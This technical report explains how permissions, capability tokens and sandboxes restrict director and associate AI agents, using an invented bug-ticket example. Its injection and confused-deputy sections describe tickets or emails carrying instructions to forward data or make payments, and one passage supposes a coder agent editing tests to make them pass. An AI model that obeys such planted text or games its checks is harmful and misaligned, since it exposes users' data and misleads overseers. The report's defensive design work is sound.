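# Permissions and Separate Sandboxes for Director and Associate AI Agents

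## What are director and associate agents, and why do they need permissions?

A director agent is an AI that receives a task, splits it and delegates the parts. An associate agent carries out one of those parts. Most papers call the director an "orchestrator" and the associate a "subagent" or "worker". Both can act outside the conversation by editing code, reading customer records and sending email. Permissions determine which of these actions each agent can take. Separate sandboxes, meaning isolated computing environments, keep the agent that did the work out of the environment where other software tests that work.

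The combination has no standard name, and its parts are older than AI agents. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources on how agents get authority to act and states that none of the underlying security principles is new. The new part is applying them to software that chooses its own actions.

### From language model to agent

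A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when other software gives it tools and carries out its requests to use them. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the developer documentation for the Claude models, describes the cycle. The application sends the model a user's message and a list of tools with the inputs each one takes. The model replies with a structured request that names a tool and supplies the arguments. The application runs the operation and sends back the result along with the conversation so far. The cycle repeats until the model replies without requesting another operation.

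That structured request is a tool call. The model never runs anything itself, so other software always receives the request and could refuse it before it takes effect. Surapani and colleagues center their review on this step. They include reading as well as writing, because an agent that fetches a private record has already done something that needs permission.

For most tools, the application's own code receives the request. For a few, such as web search, Anthropic's servers run the call and the application normally sees it only afterwards, so a company can't vet those calls one by one in its own code.

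### Directors, associates and ticket 4127

Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes how a director works. A lead agent plans the task, does some of the work itself, dispatches the rest to subagents and merges their results. Each subagent has its own context window (the text a model can see at one time), handles one bounded subtask and terminates after reporting back. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for example, the main agent writes the code and sends subagents to search a large codebase. Anthropic calls the same arrangement in its Research system "orchestrator-worker". In a different pattern, teams of long-lived agents take job after job from a queue. A short-lived associate is easier to restrict because its permission can end with its subtask.

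Because the context windows are separate, whatever one associate finds has to go through the director to reach another. Anthropic warns that after several such handoffs, critical details are often lost in the summaries, and these can include limits on what an associate may do.

This report uses one invented example throughout. A customer of a software company reports a payment bug in ticket 4127, and a support engineer asks a director agent to fix it. The director uses three associates, called the reader, the coder and the replier. The reader reads the ticket. The coder edits the program's code on a branch called fix-4127, which keeps the changes out of the running version until someone merges them, and runs the code to test it. The replier answers the customer.

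Trusted software or a person issues the first permission for the task, called the root grant, and all their other permissions derive from it. This root grant covers that ticket, that branch, code execution without network access and one reply. It lasts 60 minutes and allows two levels of delegation, so the director may delegate to an associate and the associate may delegate once more.

| | Ticket 4127 | Branch fix-4127 | Code execution, no network | Reply to the customer |
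|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director (root grant) | read | edit | run | send once |
| Reader | read | – | – | – |
| Coder | – | edit | run | – |
| Replier | – | – | – | send once |

### The chain of authority

Surapani and colleagues arrange the parties in five layers. The user is at the top, as the source of all legitimate authority. The operator is second and is the organization that configures the agent, picks its tools and issues its credentials. The director is third, the associates are fourth, and the tools, such as databases, mailboxes, file systems and web services, are at the bottom. In the example, the user is the support engineer and the operator is the software company. The user and operator limit each other. The engineer may ask for something company policy forbids, and the company may run tools this engineer has no right to use.

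The customer who wrote the ticket delegates no authority, but the customer's words still enter the system as the content of a tool. The review therefore uses two maps of the system. One shows who passed authority to whom, and the other shows where each piece of text came from and where it can flow. Tools appear on both maps because agents act on them and also take in unvetted text from them.

In practice the chain breaks easily. The director summarizes the engineer's request, and an associate gets part of the summary and calls a tool with a credential that identifies the running software but not the engineer or the task. Authentication, the check on who is calling, succeeds, but the credential lacks the information needed for authorization, the check on whether this caller may do this thing for this task. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata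 in which only 28% of organizations could trace agent actions to a human sponsor across all their environments. This is an industry survey, and they qualify the figure with "if representative".

### Prompt injection

Text from the bottom of the chain can steer the agents above it. In a prompt injection, an agent follows instructions hidden in content it reads. For example, ticket 4127 might contain a real bug report followed by an instruction to whatever agent opens it. The agent reading the ticket is allowed to read that instruction but not to follow it. It may still follow it, because the engineer's request and the customer's text both reach the model as words in the same context.

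The review's claim that a model treats all of those words as equally authoritative is a little too strong. Developers now train models to rank the operator's instructions above a stranger's, and according to the review itself, this training makes models obey strangers less often, though they still sometimes do.

The damage an injected instruction can do depends on the authority the agent holds when it obeys, and hardly at all on how cleverly the attacker wrote the instruction. An attacker gains far more from an agent that holds the company's full email credential than from one that can only read a single ticket. Surapani and colleagues therefore treat injection as a way around authorization. They doubt that filtering alone can fix it, because even a perfect filter would only detect suspicious text, not determine whether the requested operation is allowed.

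### Why an instruction is not a permission

The director could write "do not touch production" in the coder's prompt, where production is the live system that customers use. The coder would comply most of the time, but compliance isn't guaranteed, and nobody can verify it against every text an adversary might write. The instruction also leaves no record of a decision for an auditor to inspect.

A small failure rate matters more here than it would in a chatbot, because an attacker can try again. Suppose, for illustration, that an injected instruction works 2 times in 100 and that attempts are independent. An attacker who files 50 tickets then has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. That risk might be tolerable if the result were an awkward sentence in a reply, but not if it were a deleted database.

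The 2% may well shrink as models improve, but Surapani and colleagues have a further argument that doesn't depend on the current rate. Training rewards an agent for a measurable stand-in for what its designers wanted, and agents sometimes learn to satisfy the stand-in while defeating the purpose. A boundary inside the model then depends on the same component that training is changing. Surapani and colleagues would keep the training as a first filter and put the authoritative check outside the model.

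In the example, that means the coder simply has no credential that the production system accepts. If it proposes a change to production, the call fails at an enforcement point, the place every action must pass, whatever the model had concluded about the merits. (The software that makes the decision there is the policy engine.)

### The confused deputy

It is easy to withhold credentials from an agent that has no use for them, but harder to stop an agent that needs an authority for one purpose from being talked into using it for another. This is called the confused deputy problem, after a story that Norm Hardy told in *The Confused Deputy* (1988) and described as "nearly true".

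Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, kept a compiler (a program that translates source code) in a system directory. Its engineers gave the compiler a licence to write files in that directory so that it could record statistics. The directory also held the company's billing file. The compiler let users choose a file to receive debugging output, and one user chose the billing file. Because the compiler had a licence to write there, the operating system allowed the write, and the billing information was lost.

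Hardy considers the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse file names in the system directory, but some users have legitimate reasons to write there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but other files were sensitive too, and someone would have to modify the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Tymshare did let a program declare which of its two authorities it was using, but soon had programs that needed more than two. When Hardy last wrote down the rules for opening a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s. He concluded that the compiler was acting for both the user and the company, and had no way to keep their authorities separate.

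Miller, Yee and Shapiro, in *Capability Myths Demolished*, call the underlying condition ambient authority, meaning authority that a program exercises without selecting it. They compare it to a world with doors but no keys, in which a door opens by itself for anyone deemed worthy. In the same way, the system let the compiler open the billing file without requiring it to select which authority it was using.

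An AI agent can get into the same position with less effort from the attacker. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks a director to summarize the invoices in an inbox, and one of the emails contains a sentence requesting a payment. The director passes that request to a finance associate without the read-only limit. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays. Hardy's compiler followed fixed rules, whereas the agents' choices come from a probabilistic model.

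### Access lists and capabilities

Hardy's solution was to use capabilities. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), define a capability as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may access the object named in the ticket. The usual alternative is to give each object an access control list, which names those who may use it. In the table above, each column corresponds to an access control list and each row to the capabilities one agent holds.

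Under an access list, the company's mail service lists the accounts that may send mail, including the replier's. When the replier asks to send a message, the service checks only that its account is on the list, so it sends the message whether the address came from the engineer or from a line planted in the ticket. Under capabilities, the replier holds a reference that permits one reply to the customer on ticket 4127. The replier supplies only the text. It can't choose another recipient, because the reference that authorizes the message also determines where it goes.

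A careful administrator could reproduce part of this with access lists, by making the ticket's reply thread a separate object and listing the replier as its only sender. This overlap has led many people to consider the two methods equivalent, but Miller and colleagues reject that view because it compares permissions at a single moment and ignores how they change. In practice, access lists name user accounts, which administrators create and which rarely change. Associates exist for only one subtask, so someone would have to keep editing the lists to match. In a capability system, the director can give a new associate a few of its own capabilities when it creates the associate. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, later proved that access control and object capabilities differ fundamentally.

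Capabilities are only as good as their cut, though. One that covers "the email service" gives away as much as the access list did.

### Least privilege and complete mediation

Under the principle that Saltzer and Schroeder named least privilege, every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". For agents, this applies at several levels. The coder should see only the tools it needs, and its editing tool should reach only branch fix-4127. It should receive only the data the fix requires, and any permissions it delegates should be narrower than its own, or at most equal. Developers are tempted to grant more, because an agent is useful to the extent that it can improvise, and a broad set of tools leaves more room for that.

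Complete mediation, from the same paper, requires a check on every access to every object, so approval at the start of a task isn't enough. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, since the authority may have changed. In the example, a coder that passed a check in minute 5 should fail the same check in minute 61. Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted systems to refuse access by default. When a system grants access explicitly, a mistake tends to block something legitimate, and people notice and complain, whereas a mistake in a list of what to forbid tends to let something through and can go unnoticed for a long time.

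### What can go wrong

Someone may mislead an associate by planting an instruction in the material it reads. Suppose the associate assigned to read ticket 4127 finds an instruction there to forward customer data, and tries to obey. It can't do so on its own, because it can read only that ticket and has no means of sending data out. But its report to the director can pass the instruction on. The review by Surapani and colleagues cites a demonstration by Lee and colleagues in which a malicious prompt copied itself from agent to agent like a computer worm.

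A misled director is more serious because it holds every permission in the root grant and writes the instructions for all the other agents. It could use the one reply to send the wrong message or have the coder damage the branch, but it could not reach production or the other customers' tickets as long as it cannot enlarge its own grant.

An agent may also pursue its own ends, with no attacker involved. Suppose the coder's goal is to make the tests pass, and it finds that editing the tests is quicker than fixing the bug. If the tests are on the branch, the root grant doesn't prevent this, which is one reason to check finished work in a sandbox the coder can't enter. Without assuming malice, the review calls language models "unreliable authorization subjects", whose output should inform an authorization decision but never count as one.

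Agents also make mistakes. The coder might open branch fix-4172 instead of fix-4127 and start rewriting a colleague's work. Saltzer and Schroeder gave damage from accident and error as the primary reason for least privilege, ahead of deliberate misuse. The permission check stops the coder at the wrong branch whether an attacker sent it there or it misread a number.

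## How does a capability token limit what an agent can do?

In a capability system, the check that confines the coder to branch fix-4172 compares the coder's request with a token listing what its holder may do and to what. The coder sends the token with each request, and the enforcement point allows the request only if it falls within the token's limits.

### The fields of a token

Formats differ in their details, but a token for delegated work needs six fields.

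| Field | Meaning | The coder's token for ticket 4127 |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | the agent that may use the token | the coder |
| Action | what the holder may do | edit, run |
| Resource | what the holder may do it to | branch fix-4127 |
| Destination | where the holder may send data | nowhere |
| Expiry | when the token stops working | minute 45 |
| Remaining delegation depth | how many more times agents may pass the permission on | 1 |

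The director derived this token from the root grant and set it to expire at minute 45 instead of the grant's minute 60, to leave time for the reply to the customer. Delegating to the coder used one of the grant's two levels of delegation. The coder's token has an empty destination field because its code runs without network access. The replier's token lists only the customer as a destination.

None of these fields covers the quality of the work, so a coder whose token limits it to one branch can still write bad code there.

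### Attenuation as a subset test

An agent that delegates may hand on a permission as wide as its own or narrower, never wider. To enforce this rule, called attenuation, software compares the new token (the child) with the one it comes from (the parent), field by field:

```
child actions        ⊆  parent actions
child resources      ⊆  parent resources
child destinations   ⊆  parent destinations
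child expiry         ≤  parent expiry
child depth          ≤  parent depth − 1
```

The symbol ⊆ means "is a subset of", so everything on the left must also appear on the right. Delegation always changes the holder, so for that field the software instead checks that the parent token's holder created the child token.

Suppose the coder wants another associate, a tester, to run the program while the coder keeps editing. It could try to issue either of these tokens:

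| Field | Coder (parent) | Tester, no network | Tester, with network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | edit, run | run | run |
| Resource | branch fix-4127 | branch fix-4127 | branch fix-4127 |
| Destination | nowhere | nowhere | a package server |
| Expiry | minute 45 | minute 30 | minute 30 |
| Remaining depth | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Result | | passes | fails |

The token without network access passes every line of the check. The tests need a library that the sandbox lacks, so the coder tries to give the tester a token with access to a public package server. That token fails only on the destination, because the coder's own set of allowed destinations is empty, and a set containing one server is not a subset of the empty set. The coder's reason was innocent, but that doesn't affect the result. The director can't grant the access either, because its own grant has no network access, so whoever issues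 root grants would have to decide.

The software has to compare permissions one at a time. The director may read ticket 4127 and edit branch fix-4127. If the software pooled the director's actions and resources, a token to edit the ticket would appear to fall within the director's permissions, although the director may only read it. *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026) therefore requires each permission in the child token to fit inside a single permission in the parent token. The paper is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. It also treats a missing limit as no limit, so a child token that leaves out one of its parent's limits fails the check.

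Patterns can be harder to compare than lists. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026), another Internet-Draft, allows limits in the form of regular expressions, which are formulas that describe sets of text strings. No portable method exists for deciding whether one expression covers everything another does, so the draft requires a child's expression to be identical to the parent's. This rule prevents any widening of the parent's limits, but it also blocks some legitimate narrowing.

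The test also can't catch permissions that add up, because it compares one child with one parent. If the director gave each of two repliers its permission to send a single reply, both tokens would pass and the customer could get two replies. Asor acknowledges that the token format doesn't limit the number of children and leaves that limit to the infrastructure that issues the tokens. To enforce "send once", the mail service has to count the replies sent during the whole task.

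### A table entry or a signed token

Trusted software can keep all these fields in a table and give the agent only a reference to one row, such as row 17. When the coder presents the reference, the software confirms that the request comes from the coder, then reads the row to decide whether to allow it. To delegate, the coder asks the software to add a row for the tester, and the software runs the subset test before adding it. The coder can't alter its limits because it holds only the reference. Deleting a row withdraws the permission at once.

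*Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* (Sweeney, 2026), another Internet-Draft, proposes a version of this. A delegation server keeps the user's real credentials for outside services in a vault, and the agent gets a short-lived token containing only a label for a credential. When the agent makes a request, the server checks the token, uses the credential to make the call and returns only the response. A hijacked agent then has no company credential to leak, although it can still ask the server for anything its token covers. The server also checks every delegation, using a stricter rule than the test above. The child's permissions must be a strict subset of the parent's, so the coder couldn't pass on its whole permission unchanged.

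The drawback of this arrangement is that every delegation and action has to go through the server. If the server goes down, all the agents stop.

Alternatively, the agent can carry the fields itself, with a cryptographic signature that exposes any tampering. An ordinary signature covers one fixed text, so it would no longer match if the coder changed "minute 45" to "minute 30" for the tester, even though the coder is allowed to tighten the limit. The token needs a signature that lets its holder tighten the limits but not loosen them.

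### Macaroons

Birgisson, Politz and colleagues published such a design for sharing data between cloud services in *Macaroons* (2014). The design relies on HMAC, a function that computes a short value from a secret key and a text. Anyone with the key can check a text by recomputing its value. Nobody without the key can feasibly produce the right value for a new text or recover the key from a value.

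Suppose the company's code repository issues a macaroon to the director, and the director makes one for the coder:

```
s0 = HMAC(K,  identifier)
s1 = HMAC(s0, "branch is fix-4127")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "time is before minute 60")    director's macaroon
s3 = HMAC(s2, "time is before minute 45")    coder's macaroon
```

The repository starts with a secret key K and an identifier that lets it find K later. It signs the identifier with K to produce the first signature, s0. Then it adds a restriction, which Birgisson and colleagues call a caveat, by signing the words "branch is fix-4127" with s0 as the key. The result, s1, is the key for signing the second caveat, which produces s2. The director receives the identifier, both caveats in plain text and s2. The repository never sends out s0 or s1.

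To make the coder's macaroon, the director adds a caveat, signs it with s2 as the key to get s3, and hands over the longer list with s3 in place of s2. The director can do this without K and without contacting the repository. The coder could do the same for the tester with s3 as the key.

When a request arrives, the repository finds K from the identifier and recomputes the chain. If the result matches s3, nobody has changed the list. The repository then checks that every caveat holds for this request.

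Suppose the coder tries to drop the minute-45 limit. The shorter list needs s2 as its signature. The coder has only s3, the HMAC output made with s2 as the key, and can't work out s2 from it. Changing "minute 45" to "minute 90" fails too, because signing the new text also requires s2. Deleting an earlier caveat changes every signature after it. The coder can add "time is before minute 90" at the end, but the minute-45 caveat must still hold.

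A macaroon therefore needs no subset test, because an added caveat, however it is worded, can only remove requests from the set the token allows. However, a mistaken delegation goes unnoticed until someone uses the token. If the coder tried to grant the tester extra access by adding a caveat, the tester would receive a valid macaroon and learn that it lacked that access only when a service refused its request.

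The director also has to keep s2 to itself. If the coder finds s2 in a shared log, it can present the director's macaroon as its own.

A caveat can also require proof from another party. Birgisson and colleagues consider these third-party caveats their main innovation. For example, the director could give the replier a macaroon that works only with approval from a review service. The replier would take the caveat to that service, which would return a second macaroon as proof. The mail service would accept the reply only with both macaroons. The proof can expire within seconds. Before sending the proof, the replier ties it to the original macaroon so that a dishonest recipient can't reuse it elsewhere.

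Birgisson and colleagues chose HMAC for speed. On their test server, one HMAC took 2.8 microseconds, a signature with RSA (a common public-key method) took 458, and generating an RSA key pair took 54,000. They concede that macaroons' only real advantages over an older public-key system, SPKI/SDSI, are efficiency and ease of adoption. The efficiency matters less for AI agents than it did for web pages, since a language model often takes seconds to decide on a single tool call.

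### Biscuit and public keys

Checking a macaroon requires K, and anyone who has K can make a macaroon with any caveats, or with none. If the repository shared K with the mail service and the sandbox that runs the coder's program, each could create permissions as well as check them. It is safer for each service to issue its own macaroons, but the director must then manage a separate one for every service.

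Biscuit avoids this by using public-key signatures, which are made with a secret key and checked with a matching public key that cannot make them. The hosting company Clever Cloud introduced the format to developers in *Biscuit, the foundation for your authorization systems* (2021), which also describes macaroons, an existing design. Geoffroy Couprie, who developed Biscuit, said on the podcast *Security Cryptography Whatever* that he found macaroons elegant but wanted to avoid sharing a secret with every checker.

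The chain resembles the macaroon's, with key pairs in place of HMAC values. In the design proposal reposted on RustRepo as *Biscuit is an authentication and authorization token for microservices architectures*, each block of the token signs the public key of the next block, and the last secret key travels with the token. For ticket 4127 it would work like this:

1. The issuer writes the director's permissions and generates key pair A. It signs the permissions and public key A with its own root key, and sends the director the token together with secret key A.
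2. The director writes the coder's restrictions and generates key pair B. It signs the restrictions and public key B with secret key A, and sends the coder the longer token with secret key B. It keeps secret key A to itself.
3. The coder can add a block for the tester by using secret key B. To remove the director's block, it would need secret key A.

The released software, *biscuit-auth 6.0.0* on Docs.rs, builds this chain from Ed25519 signatures, a type whose keys are much quicker to generate than RSA's.

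Anyone with the issuer's public key can check the token from the first block to the last. The repository, the sandbox, the mail service and an outside auditor can all accept the same token, but none of them can create one. Each needs software that evaluates Biscuit's rules, which developers write in a variant of the logic language Datalog. Niyikiza avoids needing a logic engine by using fixed types of limit, such as a list of allowed values or a numerical range.

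### Theft and replay

Macaroons and Biscuits are bearer tokens, so anyone who has a copy of one can use it. An agent might leak a token, for example, by printing it in a log, including it in a report to the director, or following an injected instruction to reveal it. Developers can reduce this risk by having the software around the model attach the token to each request, so it never enters the context window. Other programs on the same machine might still be able to read it.

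Caveats limit the damage from a stolen token. Birgisson and colleagues suggest that the holder add some just before sending a request, so that the copy in transit works from only one network address and for only a few seconds. A thief at that address can still use the copy before it expires.

Proof of possession stops a thief who has copied a token but not the holder's secret key. The token contains the holder's public key. With every request, the holder signs a short message with the matching secret key, and the enforcement point checks the signature against the public key in the token. The thief can't produce a valid signature without the secret key.

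An attacker might also record a complete, valid request and send it again, which is called a replay. To prevent this, each signed message must be valid for only one request. Asor and Sweeney both use an existing standard for this, DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession). In Sweeney's protocol, the server checks that the signed message matches the request's method and address and contains a nonce, a value meant for a single use. The attacker then can't attach a captured signature to a different call, and a server that refuses used nonces will also reject a repeat of the original call.

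The idea already appears in the macaroons paper, as a caveat that requires a message signed with a particular private key. Niyikiza says Biscuit also closes this gap, but that is doubtful because a Biscuit token includes the last secret key, so a thief who copies the whole token gets the key too.

Proof of possession keeps a thief from using a stolen token, but the token's holder can still misuse it. If an injected instruction misleads the coder, the coder's own software signs the harmful request with a valid signature. The coder could also submit another agent's requests under its own token, so an agent that the depth limit bars from receiving a token can still benefit from one. Even so, a relayed request can't exceed the coder's own limits.

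### What OAuth token exchange records

Many web services already use OAuth, a family of standards in which an authorization server issues access tokens to applications. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020), published by the IETF as RFC 8693, standardized a way to trade one token for another, including for delegation. The director would send its token to the authorization server and ask for one that the coder can use. The new token can include an "act" (actor) entry that identifies the coder as the current actor and contains a nested entry for the director as an earlier one.

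Under the standard, the nested entries have no effect on access. As Asor points out, a service decides on access using only the token's top-level contents and the current actor, and the rest is history for auditors. That history would be a weak basis for enforcement anyway, because it identifies the earlier actors without listing what each could do. Suppose the authorization server mistakenly gave the coder access to every branch. The token would show the repository that the director came before the coder, but not that the director could grant access to only one branch.

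An authorization server can enforce attenuation by refusing to issue a token that grants more permissions than the one it receives. Enforcement then depends on that server, and every delegation needs a round trip to it. Niyikiza considers this impractical for agents that call tools in quick succession, work across several organizations or have unreliable connections.

A token can also record a false delegation history. Sweeney describes a weakness, disclosed to the IETF's OAuth working group in February 2026, that lets a compromised intermediary combine tokens from unrelated delegations. The server then issues a properly signed token for a chain of delegation that never happened.

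Some of the 2026 drafts are meant to make the record more dependable. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent format for the "act" entry. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines six ways to preserve and validate the path across several exchanges. A better record would help an auditor establish who delegated to whom, but someone still has to compare the two agents' permissions to stop the coder from using one the director never had.

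### What the 2026 Internet-Drafts add

Niyikiza and Asor put that comparison at the enforcement point. Each agent signs a token for the next one, in the JSON Web Token format that many OAuth systems already use, and the last agent presents the whole chain. The enforcement point needs only the root issuer's public key to check it, so it doesn't have to contact the authorization server. Asor sets out the procedure in eight steps, and the enforcement point refuses the request at the first failure:

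1. Check the signature on every token, starting from the trusted root key.
2. Check that each child contains a hash of its parent, which is a fingerprint of the parent's exact bytes.
3. Check that the chain isn't too long.
4. Run the subset test on each parent and child.
5. Check that no token has expired and that no child outlives its parent.
6. Check the last holder's proof of possession.
7. Look for each token on a stored list of withdrawn tokens.
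8. Check that the requested action falls inside the last token's limits.

The hash matters when a director works on several tasks, because the director may hold a broader grant for another ticket under the same key. Without the hash, someone could present the coder's token with that broader grant, and the token might pass a subset test that it would fail against its real parent.

Niyikiza also separates delegating from acting. A delegation token lets its holder create tokens for others but not call any tools, and an execution token allows tool calls. A director with only a delegation token couldn't edit the branch directly, even if it tried to follow an injected instruction to do so. When a holder derives one type from the other, the two tokens must contain different keys. The rule doesn't check whether those keys belong to different agents, so a director that can generate another key could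 issue itself an execution token unless other software prevents it.

Under the same draft, once a token restricts any of a tool's inputs, the enforcement point rejects every input that the token doesn't list. If a developer gives the coder's editing tool a new option to overwrite the branch's history, the coder can't use that option until someone adds it to the token.

Asor wants the two designs to converge, but they still have small differences. For example, both limit delegation depth with a field called `del_max_depth`, but they count depth differently. In Niyikiza's March version, a value of 2 allows two delegations, so the director can delegate to the coder and the coder to the tester. Asor defines the field as the maximum length of the chain, including the root token, so the same value allows only one delegation and the tester's token fails.

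Asor supplies a software library and a set of test chains, including forged and widened ones that a correct program must reject. The test chains can show whether independent programs accept and reject the same chains, but they don't measure how much harm the design prevents when real agents use it.

In early October 2026 the drafts stood as follows:

| Draft | What it does | Date | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
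| Niyikiza, version 00 | agents narrow tokens without a server | March 2026 | 17 September 2026 |
| Asor | the same, with the eight-step check | 27 August 2026 | 28 February 2027 |
| Sweeney | a server checks each narrowing and keeps the credentials | July 2026 | 29 January 2027 |
| Prasad and colleagues | preserves and validates the record of delegation | 15 June 2026 | 17 December 2026 |
| McGuinness | gives the record a common format | April 2026 | 1 November 2026 |

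Niyikiza's first version has expired, but Asor cites a second from 15 June, which would expire in mid-December under the IETF's six-month limit. None of the five drafts is a standard, and the IETF asks readers to cite them only as work in progress.

According to Sweeney, the IETF's OAuth working group got a new charter in June 2026 that explicitly covers agents acting for users. Another IETF group, WIMSE, which works on identity for software services, was discussing whether to adopt a general framework for agent authentication and authorization. That framework leaves the details of delegation to other documents. Several dozen individual drafts now cover some part of agent identity or delegation.

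### DeepMind's delegation capability tokens

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) propose a similar token for a much more open setting, in which agents hire other agents across the internet. They object that the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect models to tools, gives a caller either the whole tool or nothing. They suggest adding "delegation capability tokens" based on macaroons or Biscuit. A delegator would wrap the credential for a service in restrictions, such as read-only access to one Google Drive project folder, and each later agent in the chain could add more restrictions.

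In their version, an attempt to exceed the restrictions would also invalidate the token. With macaroons alone, the service refuses the request, but the token remains valid for permitted ones. To cancel the token, the service would have to record the attempt and check that record on every later request.

Tomašev and colleagues also raise a problem that attenuation doesn't address. An agent may be competent to use a permission but a poor judge of which other agents to trust with it. The subset test limits what the coder can give the tester, but it doesn't check whether the tester is reliable. They suggest separate "meta-permissions" that govern which permissions an agent may pass on, and an outside verifier that approves the transfer when the delegator can't judge the recipient.

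They present the tokens only to illustrate how developers might extend existing protocols, and do not report implementing or testing the tokens.

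## Who sets the director's own limits, and how are permissions withdrawn?

Attenuation keeps each associate within the director's permissions, but it doesn't help if those permissions are too wide. If the root grant for ticket 4127 covered every branch, the director could give the coder a token for every branch, and the token would pass the subset test. So someone has to set the director's limits before it starts work.

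In *DelegateGuard*, Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026) have a "trusted adapter" set the director's limits. This software sits outside the language model and turns the user's task into a root grant. Their system can keep every agent inside that grant, but it can't repair a grant that is too broad. The adapter in their prototype uses templates. For real deployments, they suggest combining user confirmation, the organization's policy, data labels and a description of each workflow.

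### Four sources of a root grant

A fixed template lists the permissions for one type of task. The software company could write one for bug reports that matches the root grant for ticket 4127, and trusted software would fill in the ticket and branch numbers each time. Developers can review the template before any customer's text is involved, and nothing in a ticket can change it. The template fails when a task doesn't fit the type. If the payment bug also requires a change in a second repository, the coder gets stuck. The easy remedy is to widen the template, but that grants the extra access for every later bug report when only this one needed it.

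The operator's rules cover whole classes of agents, data and actions, and can include legal duties and company policies that the engineer has never heard of. Tomašev and colleagues would let agents hold standing permissions for routine, reversible work, while high-stakes permissions would last only as long as the task and might need a person's approval. Because the operator's rules are general, one that lets support agents edit code can't specify the one branch that ticket 4127 needs. According to *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026), companies settled for permissions by job role because nobody could reissue a person's permissions for every task.

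Tran-Truong and colleagues require either the user's confirmation or an organizational rule before a grant can include a new external sink, meaning a destination outside the system. Asking the user involves the person who knows what the task is for. This approach keeps the questions few and asks them where a mistake would do serious harm.

But people who see many such questions tend to say yes. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Many of those requests may have been harmless, so the figure doesn't measure carelessness. One approval can also cover far more than the user intends. In an example from the same paper, signing in with a common type of repository credential gives the agent roughly 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, and they work on any repository the user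 can access.

A model that drafts the grant can fit it to the request, even one that no template anticipated. The task already arrives as text, which is why *Empirical Evaluation* considers per-task permissions practical for AI agents when they weren't for people. But a model can misread a vague request. If it also reads the ticket, the customer's words can influence the grant, and an injected instruction could widen the permissions before any request reaches an enforcement point. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes systems that choose permissions by how well their meaning matches the task and then issue tokens that agents can only narrow. Signing the grant stops later agents from widening it, but doesn't correct it if the model chose the wrong permissions.

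These sources work best together, with each able only to remove permissions. For ticket 4127, the operator's rules and the template could set the outer limit, a model could propose something narrower, and the engineer could confirm the reply to the customer. If the model's proposal included access to production, the template would exclude it. Someone may still label data wrongly, write too broad a template or confirm the wrong recipient. Tran-Truong and colleagues argue that people can find such mistakes much more easily in a written policy and a signed log of grants than in a decision made inside a model.

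### Delegating permissions without creating them

In DelegateGuard, creating a root grant and delegating from an existing one are separate operations. Only the adapter can create root grants. The director can only request a narrower version of a grant it already holds. If the director could create root grants, an injected instruction could lead it to issue one for the production system. No subset test would catch this, because a root grant has no parent to compare it with.

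*SentinelAgent* (2026) requires every chain of delegation to start with a human user. This makes responsibility easier to trace, but a task that starts automatically every night would need a person to authorize it in advance.

*InterSAGE* (2026) also prevents the director from creating associates' credentials itself. The director asks a trusted kernel for a credential, and the kernel checks the director's own chain, runs the subset test, checks the delegation depth and generates a new key pair for the associate. The new credential can't outlast the director's. Delegation stops when the kernel is unavailable, as it would with any central server.

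A director also shouldn't be able to define new kinds of worker. In *AgentCap* (2026), the policy engine signs the root token, and one type of agent can delegate to another only if a rule explicitly allows it. An operator might let coders delegate to testers because it has set up testers to run in a locked sandbox. If the director could register its own "tester" with different tools and no sandbox, the rule would still allow the delegation, even though the reason for allowing it no longer applied. It is safer for the director to choose from a catalogue that the operator maintains, although some tasks will need a specialist that nobody has defined yet.

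### A ceiling for the whole task

Some agents change while they work, by writing new tools, loading new instructions or starting child agents. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime (the software that runs the agents) designed for such agents. In it, an agent can expand what it can ask for without gaining permission to affect anything more.

For each task, trusted host software can write a Task Authority Manifest, which sets a ceiling on the outside effects the agents may cause, the data they may receive and the resources they may use. Child agents inherit the same ceiling or a lower one. The ceiling doesn't grant anything by itself. An agent also needs a permission for each action it takes under the ceiling. The action must then pass a policy check or get a person's approval, and fit within the budget.

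Suppose the company gives its director a reusable permission to edit any branch, because the director handles many tickets. A ceiling that allows only fix-4127 would still prevent it from editing other branches during this task. If the ceiling mistakenly included production, the director still couldn't act there without a permission for production, and a careless approval from the engineer couldn't grant one.

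The runtime can also use a model to assess requests. The model can send a request to a person or block an automatic approval, but it can't raise the ceiling.

These limits are weaker if the host doesn't write a manifest. The runtime then records one automatically, and the permissions from launch still limit what the agents can request, but the host can later grant more. The current manifest format also doesn't refuse outside effects by default. An empty list of effects forbids all of them, but leaving the list out, which a developer might do by mistake, imposes no restriction.

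Zhang reports that the runtime completed all 33 tasks in a deterministic test suite, with no unauthorized effects in 119 checks and no wrongful refusals in 119 checks. A further 42 runs used a real model, and the 12 that covered the main workflows all passed their safety checks. Zhang describes these as results for one configuration, not general rates. They are evidence that the software enforces its rules, but we can learn little from them about whether other developers would write good manifests.

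### Do directors grant sparingly?

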